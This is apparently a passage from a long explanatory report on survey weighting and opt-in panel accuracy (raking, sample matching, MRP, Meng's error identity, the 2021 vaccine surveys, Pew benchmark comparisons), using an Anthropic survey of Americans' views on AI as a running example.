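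Much of the loss probably comes from interviewing about 1,000 people in most states, whatever their population. California has about 12 percent of Americans, but no state sample was larger than New York's 1,902, so Californians made up at most 3.7 percent of respondents. Their average weight must be more than 3, and people in the smallest states must have weights far below 1. This was a reasonable tradeoff for being able to compare states. A sample spread in proportion to population would have given more precise national figures but included fewer than 100 people from Wyoming.

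The state samples do not explain all of the design effect. Anthropic gives a margin of error of 2.6 points for its New York sample of 1,902 people, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.2 points. This implies a design effect of about 1.3 within New York, which differences between state populations cannot explain. YouGov's quotas apparently left a fair amount for the weights to correct.

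For some questions, the weights may have changed the results very little. Anthropic reports that most answers did not divide sharply by party, geography or education. When people of every state and education level answer similarly, weighting some of them more heavily barely changes the percentage and makes it less precise.

### Raking

Post-stratification requires the size of every cell in the population. Analysts often know only the totals for each trait, especially when these come from different sources. A census may show how many people have degrees, and an election result may show how many people voted for each party, but neither shows how many graduates voted for each party. *Raking* uses only the totals. The analyst adjusts the weights to match the population totals for the first trait, then the second, and so on, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the earlier ones.

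Suppose that the 1,000 respondents in the example above include too many young people as well as too many graduates. The targets are 350 graduates and 650 non-graduates, and 500 people in each age group. Each pass first corrects education and then age:

| Group | Respondents | Pass 1, education | Pass 1, age | Pass 2, education | Pass 2, age | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 400 | 233 | 209 | 214 | 214 | 200 |
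| Under 50, no degree | 200 | 325 | 291 | 287 | 286 | 300 |
| 50 and over, degree | 200 | 117 | 132 | 136 | 136 | 150 |
| 50 and over, no degree | 200 | 325 | 368 | 363 | 364 | 350 |

The first step multiplies graduates by 0.58 and non-graduates by 1.63, which meets the education target but leaves age off target, with 558 people under 50. Correcting age then reduces the number of graduates to 341. After the second pass, both traits are within one person of their targets, and further passes would change almost nothing.

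The combinations are still wrong, though. The weighted sample has 214 young graduates per 1,000 people, compared with 200 in the population. More passes wouldn't help, because raking preserves the association between age and education in the original sample. Both before and after raking, the ratio of graduates to non-graduates in the sample is twice as high for the young as for the old. In the population, it is about 1.6 times as high.

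Song and Hong measured how much error raking leaves in a larger table. They compared a million fictional Koreans generated by Nvidia with the population register. Before weighting, the share of some groups defined by sex, age and province was off by up to 1.8 percentage points. Raking on the three traits reduced the largest error to 0.7 points. Post-stratification on the 204 combinations of these traits eliminated the error, as it always does when the sample includes someone from every combination.

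Errors of this size matter little for a national percentage but may matter more for a single group, such as young adults. Sarig and colleagues advise against relying on raked weights for single-group results if the researchers know how common each combination of characteristics is in the population.

### Large weights and empty cells

Any of these methods can give a few people very large weights. Suppose a group makes up 10 percent of the population but only 10 of the 1,000 respondents. Each of those 10 respondents gets a weight of 10, and the design effect rises to about 1.8. One careless answer from this group moves the national result by a percentage point.

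Analysts often cap such weights, which is called *trimming*. If the analyst caps the weights at 5 and spreads the difference over everyone else, the design effect falls to about 1.2 and the margin of error falls from 4.2 points to 3.3. But the group then counts as 5 percent of the population instead of 10. If 80 percent of the group want a slowdown, compared with 50 percent of everyone else, the expected result falls from 53 percent to 51.5, and the added bias roughly cancels the gain in precision. If the group differed from everyone else by only 10 points, trimming would shift the result by half a point and would be worth doing.

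There is no single correct limit on weights. Song and Hong report that South Korea's rules for election polls allow weighting ratios between 0.7 and 1.5 for sex, age group and region. In one test of weighting methods, Pew Research Center trimmed intermediate weights at the 5th and 95th percentiles but did not trim the final weights. Anthropic does not mention trimming.

Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell. If nobody in a group answered, p is zero and the weight q/p is undefined. An analyst can count one person's answer ten times, but needs at least one answer from the group to do so.

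When a cell is empty, the usual solution is to merge it with a similar one. To avoid empty cells, Pew combined people aged 18 to 24 with those aged 25 to 34, and people who had not finished high school with those who had finished it but gone no further. The analyst then assumes that the people who answered can stand in for the ones who are missing. Raking relies on a similar assumption that is easier to miss. It works as long as the sample has someone in each category being matched, so it may run without warning when there are no older graduates. Their cell stays at zero through every pass, so younger graduates make up the whole total for graduates, and older non-graduates make up the whole total for older people.

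Merging is less convincing when the sample excludes an entire group, such as Americans who do not use the internet. Weighting on age and education can give more influence to older internet users with little schooling, but it cannot add people who are offline.

### Sample matching

In *sample matching*, the company tries to choose respondents with the right combinations of traits. It draws a random *target sample* from a large, trusted file of people, such as the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, then looks in its own panel for someone who resembles each person in that sample. For a 25-year-old woman with a degree, it looks for a panelist of the same age, gender and education. This preserves the combination of traits, unlike a separate quota on each.

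An exact match may not exist, so YouGov looks for the closest panelist. It calculates how far apart two people are on each trait and adds up the distances, giving more weight to the traits that matter most for the survey. A very large weight on one trait forces a nearly exact match on it.

Bucknell University's *About This YouGov Survey* describes a typical case. YouGov interviewed 1,081 people and kept the 1,000 who best matched a sample drawn from the 2018 American Community Survey on gender, age, race and education. It then combined the two groups and used a statistical model to estimate how likely a person with given traits was to come from each. Respondents whose traits were more common in the American Community Survey sample than among the respondents received larger weights.

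YouGov's *YG Matching and weighting basic description 2024* (2026) justifies the method by noting that a random target sample would give unbiased estimates. But YouGov interviews volunteers who share some traits with the people in the target sample, not those people themselves. As *Bit by Bit* points out, if people join panels because they need money, a sample matched on age and sex will still contain too many poor people.

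Matching also needs a large pool to choose from. Pew Research Center tested this by selecting 1,500 people from pools of different sizes. With a pool of 2,000, the average bias was one percentage point higher than with raking. Matching did better only once the pool reached 3,500, and its advantage was never more than about 0.3 points. In the Bucknell survey, YouGov discarded only 81 of 1,081 people, so that final selection can't have changed the sample much. None of the companies in Pew's study that regularly use matching rely on it alone.

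### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

The methods described so far change who is in the sample or how much their answers count. *Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) instead estimates opinion in every cell, including cells with no respondents, and then averages the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of the population.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues tried this on a lopsided sample in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. They ran a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, and 345,858 people took part. Men made up 93 percent of participants but 47 percent of voters, and people under 30 made up 65 percent of participants but 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost to Barack Obama.

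The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Each daily estimate used four days of answers, or about 67,000 interviews on average. Most cells must therefore have been empty on any given day, which made ordinary post-stratification impossible.

MRP first fits a regression model that predicts a person's vote from all of these traits. The estimate for women over 65 in Wyoming, for example, draws on women of other ages, older men, and other people in Wyoming. When a category has few respondents, the model pulls its estimated effect toward the average for that trait, so that a few unusual answers can't produce an extreme result. As more people in the category respond, their answers count for more.

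The second step is post-stratification, in which the estimate for each cell counts in proportion to the cell's size:

national estimate = Σ(N × ŷ) / ΣN

Here N is the number of voters in a cell and ŷ is the model's estimate of their support for Obama. Census surveys do not ask about party, so the researchers took the cell sizes from 2008 exit polls of 101,638 voters.

On the day before the election, the MRP estimate was within 0.6 percentage points of Obama's actual share of the two-party vote, and the average error across the states and the District of Columbia was 2.5 points. The method seemed to work even for women aged 65 and over, who are unlikely to be on a gaming platform. Its estimate of their support for Obama was 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the 2012 exit poll. Gelman, Goel and colleagues also raked the same answers in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative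 Data*. The raked estimates were far more plausible than the raw ones but seemed to consistently overstate Obama's support.

This is impressive, though the researchers published the analysis after the election and had unusually good predictors, since a person's party and previous vote strongly predict their next vote. With weaker predictors, MRP could still produce an estimate for every cell, but the estimates would be less trustworthy. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) used 117,844 cells for the 2020 election. They also stress that the estimates may be biased if participation depends on opinion in ways the model does not capture.

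MRP can avoid the extreme weights that raking sometimes produces. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) compared the two methods on a survey about whether people changed their names when they married. Many of the raking weights were above 30, and the raked estimate had a standard deviation about 30 percent higher than the MRP estimate. But raking better matched one combination of traits that neither method directly adjusted for.

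The choice also depends on how many questions a survey asks. Analysts normally fit a new MRP model for each question, whereas a single set of weights works for every question and can be published with the data. Weights are therefore convenient for a survey like Anthropic's, which covers dozens of hopes, fears and policies.

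## When does weighting remove bias, and when does it fail?

Weighting removes bias when the people who answered in each group think like the people in that group who did not. Nobody can check this from the survey alone, because it records only the views of those who answered. But statisticians know fairly precisely what conditions weighting requires and how large the error can be when they aren't met.

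### Three conditions for valid weights

Epidemiologists face a similar problem. People choose whether to smoke, so a researcher who compares smokers with non-smokers has to worry about every other difference between them. *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys* (Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues, 2017) draws on methods from such fields to describe three elements that determine a survey's selection bias. Mercer's slides, *Selection bias and models in nonprobability sampling* (2017), also present these elements as conditions.

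*Exchangeability* means that the analyst has measured every trait related both to taking part and to the answer, so that within each weighting cell, taking part is unrelated to what people think. A survey about AI fails this condition if people who enjoy new technology are more likely both to join online panels and to welcome AI. Weighting by age and education treats two 40-year-old graduates as interchangeable, even if one is much more enthusiastic about gadgets than the other.

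*Positivity* means no kind of person with distinct views is entirely missing from the panel. An opt-in panel misses people who are offline, but Brick, in Bailey and Brick, suspects offline people are only a small part of those who would never join. Someone who distrusts technology companies may well refuse to hand over personal details for a few dollars. Suppose such refusers make up 10 percent of adults, and 80 percent of them want AI development to slow down, compared with 50 percent of everyone else. The true figure is 53 percent, but even a perfectly weighted panel will give 50.

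*Composition* means that the weighted sample has the right mix of the traits that matter. The 2023 experiment in which Americans wrote rules for Claude could fail this condition because the researchers were unable to balance participants on race. The sample may have included every racial group but in the wrong proportions, which would bias the results if views on the rules differed by race.

Weights can correct only the sample's composition, and only if the analyst knows the right proportions. For AI use, those proportions are hard to know. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home in late 2025. That estimate comes from the survey itself, so it can't show whether YouGov's panel has too many such people.

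A random sample in which everyone responds meets all three conditions on average, even for unmeasured traits. Mercer points out that a sample of volunteers is sure to match the population only on the traits its design controls.

### When supporters are twice as likely to join

Suppose that 30 percent of people in every demographic cell favor AI, and that these people are twice as likely as others to join a panel. In a cell of 10,000 women under 35 with degrees, 3,000 favor AI. If 2 percent of them join, and 1 percent of the other 7,000, the panel gets 60 supporters and 70 others. Supporters are 46 percent of the panelists in this cell and, by the same arithmetic, in every other cell.

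Demographic weights can't change that. A weight of 1.4 for young women with degrees multiplies both the 60 and the 70, so the figure for that cell stays at 46 percent. Every other cell is also at 46 percent, so any weighted average of them is too. The sample could match the census exactly on age, gender, education, race and state, and the estimate would still be 16 points too high.

Would it help to weight on something closer to the attitude itself? Suppose that half the population uses AI, and that 50 percent of users and 10 percent of non-users favor it, in every demographic cell. Suppose also that the analyst somehow knows the true share of users. The benefit then depends on why people join:

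| Who is twice as likely to join | Result with demographic weights | Result after also weighting on AI use | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use AI, whatever they think of it | 37% | 30% | 30% |
| People who favor AI, whether or not they use it | 46% | 42% | 30% |

If people join because they use AI, weighting on AI use removes the whole error. If they join because they favor AI, the same weights remove only about a quarter of the error, because supporters are still overrepresented among both users and non-users. Both patterns would produce a panel with too many AI users, so an analyst couldn't tell from that excess alone which one applied. The factor of two is invented, and how much attitudes to AI affect participation in practice is a separate empirical question.

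### How weighting can make an estimate worse

*Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (Enns and Marshall, 2026) describes a political survey with too few less-educated respondents. Those who do respond are much more interested in politics than their peers, so the survey overstates political interest among the less educated. Weighting by education then gives these unusual respondents more influence.

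The same thing could happen with AI. In the earlier example, graduates are 60 percent of the sample but 35 percent of the population. In the population, 40 percent of graduates and 60 percent of everyone else want a slowdown, so the true figure is 53 percent. If the non-graduates who answer have followed AI news unusually closely, 75 percent of them might want a slowdown. The unweighted result would then be 54 percent, because the surplus of graduates happens to offset the stronger support for a slowdown among the non-graduates who answered. Weighting would remove the surplus and give 63 percent, increasing the error from one point to ten even though the sample would now match the population on education.

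Mercer's slides cite a comparison of 17 online samples from 2013 in which weighting increased the error in 12. A closer demographic match is therefore not proof of a more accurate answer. This isn't a reason to stop weighting, since analysts would rarely know that two errors were canceling out.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a way to express the error of any sample average as the product of three quantities. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives the formula:

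error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

N is the size of the population and n is the number of people who answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much answers vary across the population. For a yes-or-no question it is largest, at 0.5, when opinion splits evenly. Meng calls ρ the *data defect correlation*. It is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and the answer.

Let R be 1 for each person in the population who answered and 0 for each person who did not. The sample average minus the population average equals the covariance between R and the answer, divided by the share of the population that answered. Rewriting the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives the formula. The derivation requires no assumption about how people entered the sample, so the result is exact for both random samples and volunteers, provided that people answer truthfully.

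Random selection typically keeps ρ around 1/√N, which is about 0.00006 in a population of 270 million. When people select themselves, ρ is not guaranteed to be that small.

For a survey the size of Anthropic's (n = 51,993), a population of about 270 million and an evenly split answer, the square root is about 72. With a correlation of 0.001, the error is 0.001 × 72 × 0.5 = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of about 190 people would typically be as accurate. This example illustrates the error in an unweighted average. It does not estimate the error in Anthropic's survey, because nobody knows that survey's correlation.

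Even a correlation of 0.001 can reflect a noticeable difference in rates of joining. In this example, people on one side of the question are about 15 percent more likely to take part, with about 206 of every million answering compared with 179 of every million on the other side. In the earlier example, where supporters were twice as likely to join, the correlation in a sample of this size would still be only about 0.005.

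Meng found a correlation of about that size in a large national study of the 2016 US election, which YouGov ran mostly with members of its opt-in panel. The raw answers implied a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and planning to vote for Donald Trump. Meng calculates that with this correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

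Applying the −0.005 figure directly to a survey about AI would be a mistake, because the question is different and the correlation's meaning depends on what share of the population responds. When 1 percent responds, a correlation of 0.005 corresponds to a difference of about 10 percent in people's likelihood of responding. When only one person in 5,000 responds, it corresponds to a roughly twofold difference.

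An analyst also cannot estimate the correlation from the sample itself, because everyone in the sample has R = 1. Meng could calculate it only because the election revealed the actual vote share. There is no equivalent result for values about AI, so an analyst can use the formula to calculate the error that a given amount of self-selection would cause, but not to find out how much self-selection there is.

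#### The identity with weights

Weighting changes two terms in the error formula. The correlation is now between people's answers and their weights, with a weight of zero for everyone who did not take part. The term √((N − n)/n) becomes √((1 − f + CV²)/f), where f is n/N and CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. This term grows as the weights become more uneven, so weighting reduces the error only if it shrinks the correlation by a larger factor.

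Anthropic's margin of error implies a design effect of roughly 2, which increases the second term by a factor of about 1.4. A correlation that began at 0.001 would then have to fall below about 0.0007 before weighting reduced the error. In the example where 46 percent of every cell favored AI, weighting would lower the correlation by exactly enough to offset the larger second term, so the error would stay at 16 points.

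If analysts knew each person's chance of joining, they could weight each response by the inverse of that chance and remove the bias on average. In the example above, supporters of AI would then count half as much as everyone else. But analysts have to estimate these chances, and Meng thinks errors in the estimates leave almost no hope of reducing the correlation to the level found in a random sample.

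### The US vaccine surveys of 2021

In early 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was meanwhile counting first doses, which made it possible to check the answers. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared the three with the CDC's count:

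| Survey | How it found respondents | Typical number of responses | Weights | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations to a sample of active Facebook users | 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state and some undisclosed traits | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to randomly chosen households | 75,000 per wave | Age, sex, education, race or ethnicity, state, household size | 14 points |
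| Axios-Ipsos | A panel that Ipsos recruited from random addresses | 1,000 per wave | Gender, age, education, race, region, income and others | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. Delphi-Facebook's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and far from the CDC figure. By April, its estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Bradley and colleagues call the size of this equivalent random sample the *bias-adjusted effective sample size*. Unlike the effective sample size from Kish's formula, it accounts for bias as well as random error.

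Part of the problem was that Delphi-Facebook didn't weight on education or race. People with no more than a high school education made up 39 percent of adults but 21 percent of its weighted sample, and they were less likely to have had the vaccine. But Household Pulse weighted on both and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points in late May. Vaccinated people were presumably more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education. Bradley and colleagues suspect that politics and rural residence, which Household Pulse didn't weight on, contributed to the error.

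To test how much the weights mattered, they also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave from March using only age and gender, roughly as Delphi-Facebook did. The error rose by one point, to 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook's error at the time was 11 points. The difference between the two surveys' errors must therefore have come mostly from who was in the samples before weighting, along with any effects of question wording.

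The evidence was mixed on whether large surveys are useful for comparisons when their totals are wrong. In March, the two large surveys' rankings of states by vaccination rate barely resembled the CDC's, with rank correlations of about 0.3. By May, the correlations had risen to between 0.7 and 0.8, though both surveys had overstated how fast vaccination was increasing.

None of this directly tests an opt-in panel like YouGov's, because Household Pulse chose its households at random and Delphi-Facebook drew samples from Facebook's users. Small surveys can also be wrong. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC figure. The comparison does show that neither a large sample nor demographic weighting removed the error when respondents differed from the public on what the survey measured.

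An error on vaccination doesn't prove that the same surveys were wrong about everything else. Bradley and colleagues argue, though, that once a sample has failed one check, researchers need a positive reason to trust its other results and can't just acknowledge that bias is possible.

The point about size also applies to AI training. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, note that developers commonly align models with the preferences of self-selected people, and that the resulting biases do not shrink as the dataset grows. They add that these biases are hard to separate from a model after training, whereas a pollster can at least reweight a survey later. They recommend relying more on explicit principles than on observed preferences, though someone still has to choose the principles.

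### What a margin of error means for volunteers

If a pollster drew a random sample many times, the estimate would fall within the 95 percent margin of error of the true figure about 95 times in 100. With an opt-in sample like YouGov's, the margin describes only how much the results would vary around the figure the panel tends to give if the survey were repeated with the same panel and methods. That figure matches the public's only if the weights have removed all the bias.

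When a survey's margin of error is very narrow, even a small bias can leave the truth outside the interval. Anthropic's margin of 0.6 points implies a standard error of about 0.3 points. Meng shows that if the bias is twice the standard error, which is 0.6 points here, a nominal 95 percent interval contains the truth only about half the time. At five times the standard error, or 1.5 points, it almost never does. With a margin of 3.1 points, as for a simple random sample of 1,000, the interval would still contain the truth about 85 percent of the time despite a bias of 1.5 points. The smaller survey would be no more accurate, but its wider margin would better reflect its likely error.

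The blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) argues that big surveys seem paradoxical only because people draw error bars that don't show the total error. However, calculating the total error requires knowing the bias. Brick doubts that confidence intervals from opt-in panels are robust, since estimates of precision generally depend even more on the model's assumptions than estimates of the percentage do.

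In its code, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) asks researchers to report the precision of a non-probability sample only if they also describe the model behind the figure, how they checked its assumptions and how they calculated the result. Anthropic labels its figure a "margin of sampling error", which is accurate in a limited sense, but its appendix does not describe such a model.

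It may be more informative to ask how lopsided participation would have to be to overturn a result. If s is the weighted share giving an answer, and those people were k times as likely to take part as others in the same cell, the true share is roughly:

s / (s + k × (1 − s))

Anthropic found that 71 percent of Americans want government involvement in AI. For the true figure to be 50 percent, supporters would have to have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. For the 64 percent who worry about job loss, the ratio is about 1.8. For the 52 percent who want more than a minimal government role in child safety, it is only 1.08, so that majority is not secure despite the published margin of error of 0.6 points.

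### Does it matter how the sample was drawn?

Statisticians call Neyman's position *design-based* because it justifies conclusions by how the sample was selected. Under the *model-based* alternative, a sample is good if its make-up is right, however it was selected. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, traces this approach to the statistician Richard Royall, who treated sampling as a form of prediction, in which the analyst uses the people who answered to predict what the others would have said. This requires the two groups to be alike in the relevant ways, and random selection is only one way to achieve that.

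Royall and his colleague Jay Herson showed in 1973 that if a sample is balanced, meaning it has the right average on every trait that affects the answer, many common estimates remain unbiased even when the analyst is wrong about how those traits affect it. For example, an analyst might think that worry about AI rises with age when it actually falls. If the sample has the right mix of ages, this mistake may not bias the estimate.

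Zhao also argues that researchers who draw random samples already rely on balance, whether or not they admit it. Random selection matches the population only on average, and any particular sample can be lopsided. The US National Comorbidity Survey, a study of mental health, drew a random sample that was 47.5 percent men, and its researchers then adjusted it to 49.1 percent. A similar German survey adjusted for employment status but not for race, and an Australian one made no such adjustments. Design-based theory provides no basis for judging which of them was right, or for improving a sample that researchers cannot draw at random.

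Nonresponse strengthens this case. Enns and Marshall report that even the most rigorous American probability surveys get answers from only two or three of every 100 people invited. These surveys therefore also depend on the assumption that respondents resemble nonrespondents with the same measured traits. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, so they have an interest in concluding that sample type is no longer a reliable sign of quality, but their basic point holds.

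An analyst can verify balance only on traits that the survey measured and for which population figures exist. Zhao concedes much of this. Social scientists often study a question because they do not know what the answer depends on, and if they knew their sample was balanced on everything relevant, they would hardly need the study. Neyman had made much the same complaint about purposive selection.

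The model-based approach worked well in the Xbox election polls, where conditions were good. Mercer explains their success in terms of the three conditions. Data on party identification made exchangeability plausible, and exit polls supplied the composition of the electorate. For positivity, the sample was large enough that the 1 percent of participants over 65 still numbered about 3,400. For AI, it is less clear which trait would make exchangeability plausible as party identification did, and there has been no national vote on AI from which to take the proportions.

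Random contact also helps even when the response rate is low. Bailey illustrates this with a population in which the people keenest to answer surveys also hold unusual views. If a pollster hears from the 20 keenest people in a large population, their views will be very unusual. If the pollster first picks a small group at random and then hears from the 20 keenest people in it, their views will be less extreme, because the group contains few of the most eager people. The result is still biased, but less so than without the random first step, which opt-in panels lack.

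## How accurate are opt-in panels when their answers can be checked?

Where answers can be checked, opt-in samples of American adults have typically been off by an average of 5 to 10 percentage points, even after weighting. Researchers check a sample by comparing its weighted answers with benchmarks from official records or large government surveys, on topics such as smoking or receiving food stamps. For example, Donald Trump won 47 percent of the vote in 2020, so a survey estimate of 42 percent is off by 5 points. Benchmarks contain errors too, since most come from other surveys, but those surveys are expensive and get high response rates.

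### Pew's comparison of six samples

Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, published in 2023, tested six samples of US adults from 2021. Three came from probability-based panels, which recruit at random, and three were opt-in. Pew compared their weighted answers with benchmarks on 28 subjects. When a question had several possible answers, Pew averaged the size of the error across them, ignoring whether each figure was too high or too low. On smoking, for instance, it averaged the errors for daily smokers, occasional smokers, former smokers and people who had never really smoked.

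| | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all adults | 2.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Most and least accurate sample | 2.3 and 3.0 points | 5.0 and 6.4 points |
| Share of benchmarks with an error above 5 points | 11% | 51% |
| Share of benchmarks with an error below 2 points | 52% | 20% |
| Average error, ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 to 3.8 points | 11.2 points |
| Average error, Hispanic adults | 3.6 to 3.8 points | 10.8 points |
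| Average error, ages 65 and over | 1.7 to 2.6 points | 2.6 points |

Even the least accurate probability panel did better than the most accurate opt-in sample. The opt-in samples did well on citizenship, English proficiency and how people had voted in 2020, but badly on government benefits and work. On average, they overestimated the share of adults who had received food stamps in the past year by 16 points and the share who had received Social Security by 15. They underestimated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12 points.

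All three probability panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, apparently because people who are active in civic life are more likely to join a panel, even when the invitation is random.

An earlier study was less favorable to random recruitment. In 2016, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to nine opt-in samples of about 1,000 people each, supplied by eight companies, and compared the results with 20 benchmarks. Average errors ranged from 5.8 to 10.1 points. Pew's own probability-based panel ranked fifth of the ten samples. It was off by an average of 4.1 points on most subjects but by 13.4 on civic and political engagement, probably because Pew had recruited its members at the end of a 20-minute telephone survey about politics. The two studies used different benchmarks, so we can't tell from their averages whether opt-in samples improved between 2016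 and 2021.

Opt-in samples seem to be less reliable for single groups than for the whole country. In *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels*, Dutwin (2025) concedes that their national estimates often come close to benchmarks but writes that estimates for particular groups are less stable. He runs a competing panel that recruits at random, so his concession is more persuasive than his criticism, but Pew's figures support the criticism. An AI developer that asked an opt-in panel what young adults want would be relying on the age group for which Pew found the largest errors.

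### Do more quotas and weights help?

In the 2016 study, how closely a sample matched the population's demographics was a poor guide to its accuracy. The most accurate sample had the closest match on gender, age, race, ethnicity and education before weighting, but the two least accurate samples ranked second and third. This suggests that demographic imbalance didn't cause most of these errors. A sample can have the right share of Hispanic respondents, for example, and still be wrong about Hispanic Americans if the ones who answer differ from the rest.

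Four of the nine samples came with quotas but no weights, and Pew concluded that a few broad quotas were not enough for at least some of them. All nine samples overestimated how many people do volunteer work, by 23 points on average, whether or not the company supplied weights. Across ages and education levels, people who agree to take surveys also seem to agree to other requests.

*Quota Controls in Survey Research* (Gittelman, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) found that adding quotas on race, ethnicity and education did not bring results closer to benchmarks from large national surveys. The study used data from the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry research body. Weighting on demographics generally did not help either when companies had already used demographics to select the sample. Some methods that selected people on other traits did better, but they required companies to screen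 far more people than they interviewed.

Pew's results are at most weak evidence against this. Its more accurate samples were balanced on education and income, while the less accurate ones tended to be balanced only on gender, age and region. But the companies behind the more accurate samples also kept their surveys open for longer and differed from the others in many other ways. With only nine samples, Pew could not tell which differences mattered.

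Other comparisons also suggest that demographic adjustments improve accuracy less in opt-in samples than in probability samples. Jerit and Barabas (2023), in *Are Nonprobability Surveys Fit for Purpose?*, cite a 2018 study by MacInnis and colleagues that used 40 benchmarks. Weighting on the main demographic traits made the probability samples more accurate but improved the opt-in samples only some of the time. Shackman (2026), writing for the American Evaluation Association, summarizes a 2025 review of such comparisons by Jeremy Freese and Olivia Jin. Freese and Jin found that quotas did not reduce bias enough on several subjects, including voting, health behavior and, of particular concern for surveys about AI, the use of technology.

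Political variables may be more useful. Sample I, the most accurate in Pew's 2016 study, had an average error of 5.8 points, compared with 7.2 for the next best. The company that supplied it had adjusted for party, ideology, interest in politics, voter registration and internet use as well as demographics. Two of these were also benchmarks, which gave the sample an advantage, so Pew repeated the comparison without them. Pew also tried replacing the company's weights with its own standard ones. Sample I still came first each time, so its accuracy must have come partly from how the company recruited or selected people. Pew had only one survey from this company and could not test how much the political variables had contributed.

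More elaborate statistics seem to matter less, since sample matching did at most slightly better than raking in Pew's later test of weighting methods.

Adjusting for an attitude also prevents a survey from measuring it. If a company balanced its sample on trust in technology using a figure from another survey, its own result for trust in technology would reproduce that figure. The company would also need the figure to be accurate. Anthropic's survey avoided these problems by balancing only on demographics and state, but it then lacked the kind of adjustment that may have helped sample I.

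Using several companies offers some protection. Shackman describes a study by Murray-Watters and colleagues, who gave one questionnaire to eight companies that all used quotas. The estimates varied widely, and averaging them reduced the worst errors. But averaging relies on companies erring in different directions, so it would have done little for the estimates of volunteering in 2016, which were all too high.

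### Elections and experiments

Opt-in samples have done much better at measuring votes. In Pew's 2021 comparison, each of the six samples had an average error below 2 points on the candidates' shares of the 2020 vote. By 2024, opt-in surveys had become the most common method for election polls in the United States, according to slides from the National Academies (2024).

Voting is an unusually favorable test, however, because pollsters can weight on party and previous vote. Each election also shows them how wrong they were, so they can correct their methods. Jerit and Barabas add that some pollsters may adjust their results toward those of other polls, so an opt-in poll could benefit from the accuracy of a random-sample poll. Polls still sometimes fail together, as they did in the 2015 British general election. An investigation found that the main cause was samples with too many Labour supporters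 and too few Conservatives.

Survey experiments can use a less representative sample. Suppose researchers want to know whether people are more willing to support an AI law if it is called "safety testing" rather than "regulation". They show each description to a randomly chosen half of the respondents and compare the two halves. The panel may be too favorable to AI laws in general, but this affects both halves equally. If the wording has about the same effect on everyone, researchers can measure that effect with any group of people.

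Jerit and Barabas describe a project that repeated 27 experiments and found that even unrepresentative samples usually gave useful estimates of the experiments' effects. They warn against reading too much into this result. All 27 experiments concerned persuasion and attitude formation, and the project checked only six traits, such as age and party, for differences in effects. If people who avoid panels react differently to the word "regulation" than panel members do, an experiment run on a panel won't detect the difference.

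Jerit and Barabas recommend judging a sample by its *fitness for purpose*, meaning whether it suits the conclusion researchers want to draw. They consider opt-in samples reasonable for experiments and for trying out new questions, but much less suitable than probability samples for estimating how many people hold a view. By this standard, it is sensible to use an opt-in panel to test which description of an AI law is more popular, but less so to estimate what percentage of Americans want the law.

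A difference between two groups on an opt-in panel does not reliably show that the same difference exists in the population, though researchers sometimes assume that group differences are accurate even when a sample's totals are not. In 2016, Pew Research Center used each of the nine opt-in samples to estimate how several traits were related to four outcomes, including daily smoking and health coverage, with other demographics held constant. It then checked whether each relationship had the right direction and statistical significance. The samples were right 31 times out of 36 for having a college degree, but only three times for being Black and once for being Hispanic. Jerit and Barabas report that other studies of relationships have had conflicting results.

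### People who give false answers

The large errors for young and Hispanic adults in Pew Research Center's 2021 comparison may be due more to untruthful answers than to who joins a panel. The survey asked about four government benefits: food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation. Only 0.1 percent of American adults received three or more of them in the previous year, but 6 to 9 percent of adults in the opt-in samples said they had, as did 15 to 18 percent of those who gave their age as under 30.

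Opt-in panels probably don't contain so many members of such a tiny group. Pew thinks a more likely explanation is *bogus respondents*, people who make little or no effort to answer truthfully. Many of them seem to say yes to everything. On average, 8 percent of adults in the opt-in samples said yes to at least 10 of 16 yes-or-no questions, compared with 1 percent in the probability panels. Some may suspect that answering no will disqualify them from a paid survey, for example that saying they have never vaped will end a survey about vaping.

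Young or Hispanic people do not necessarily lie more, because someone who answers carelessly or strategically about benefits may answer questions about age and ethnicity the same way. On the 2021 survey, respondents chose their year of birth from a menu with recent years at the top, so claiming to be 25 took less scrolling than claiming to be 70. Almost nobody who claimed to be 65 or older said yes to 10 or more questions, which may be why the opt-in samples were nearly as accurate as the probability panels for that group.

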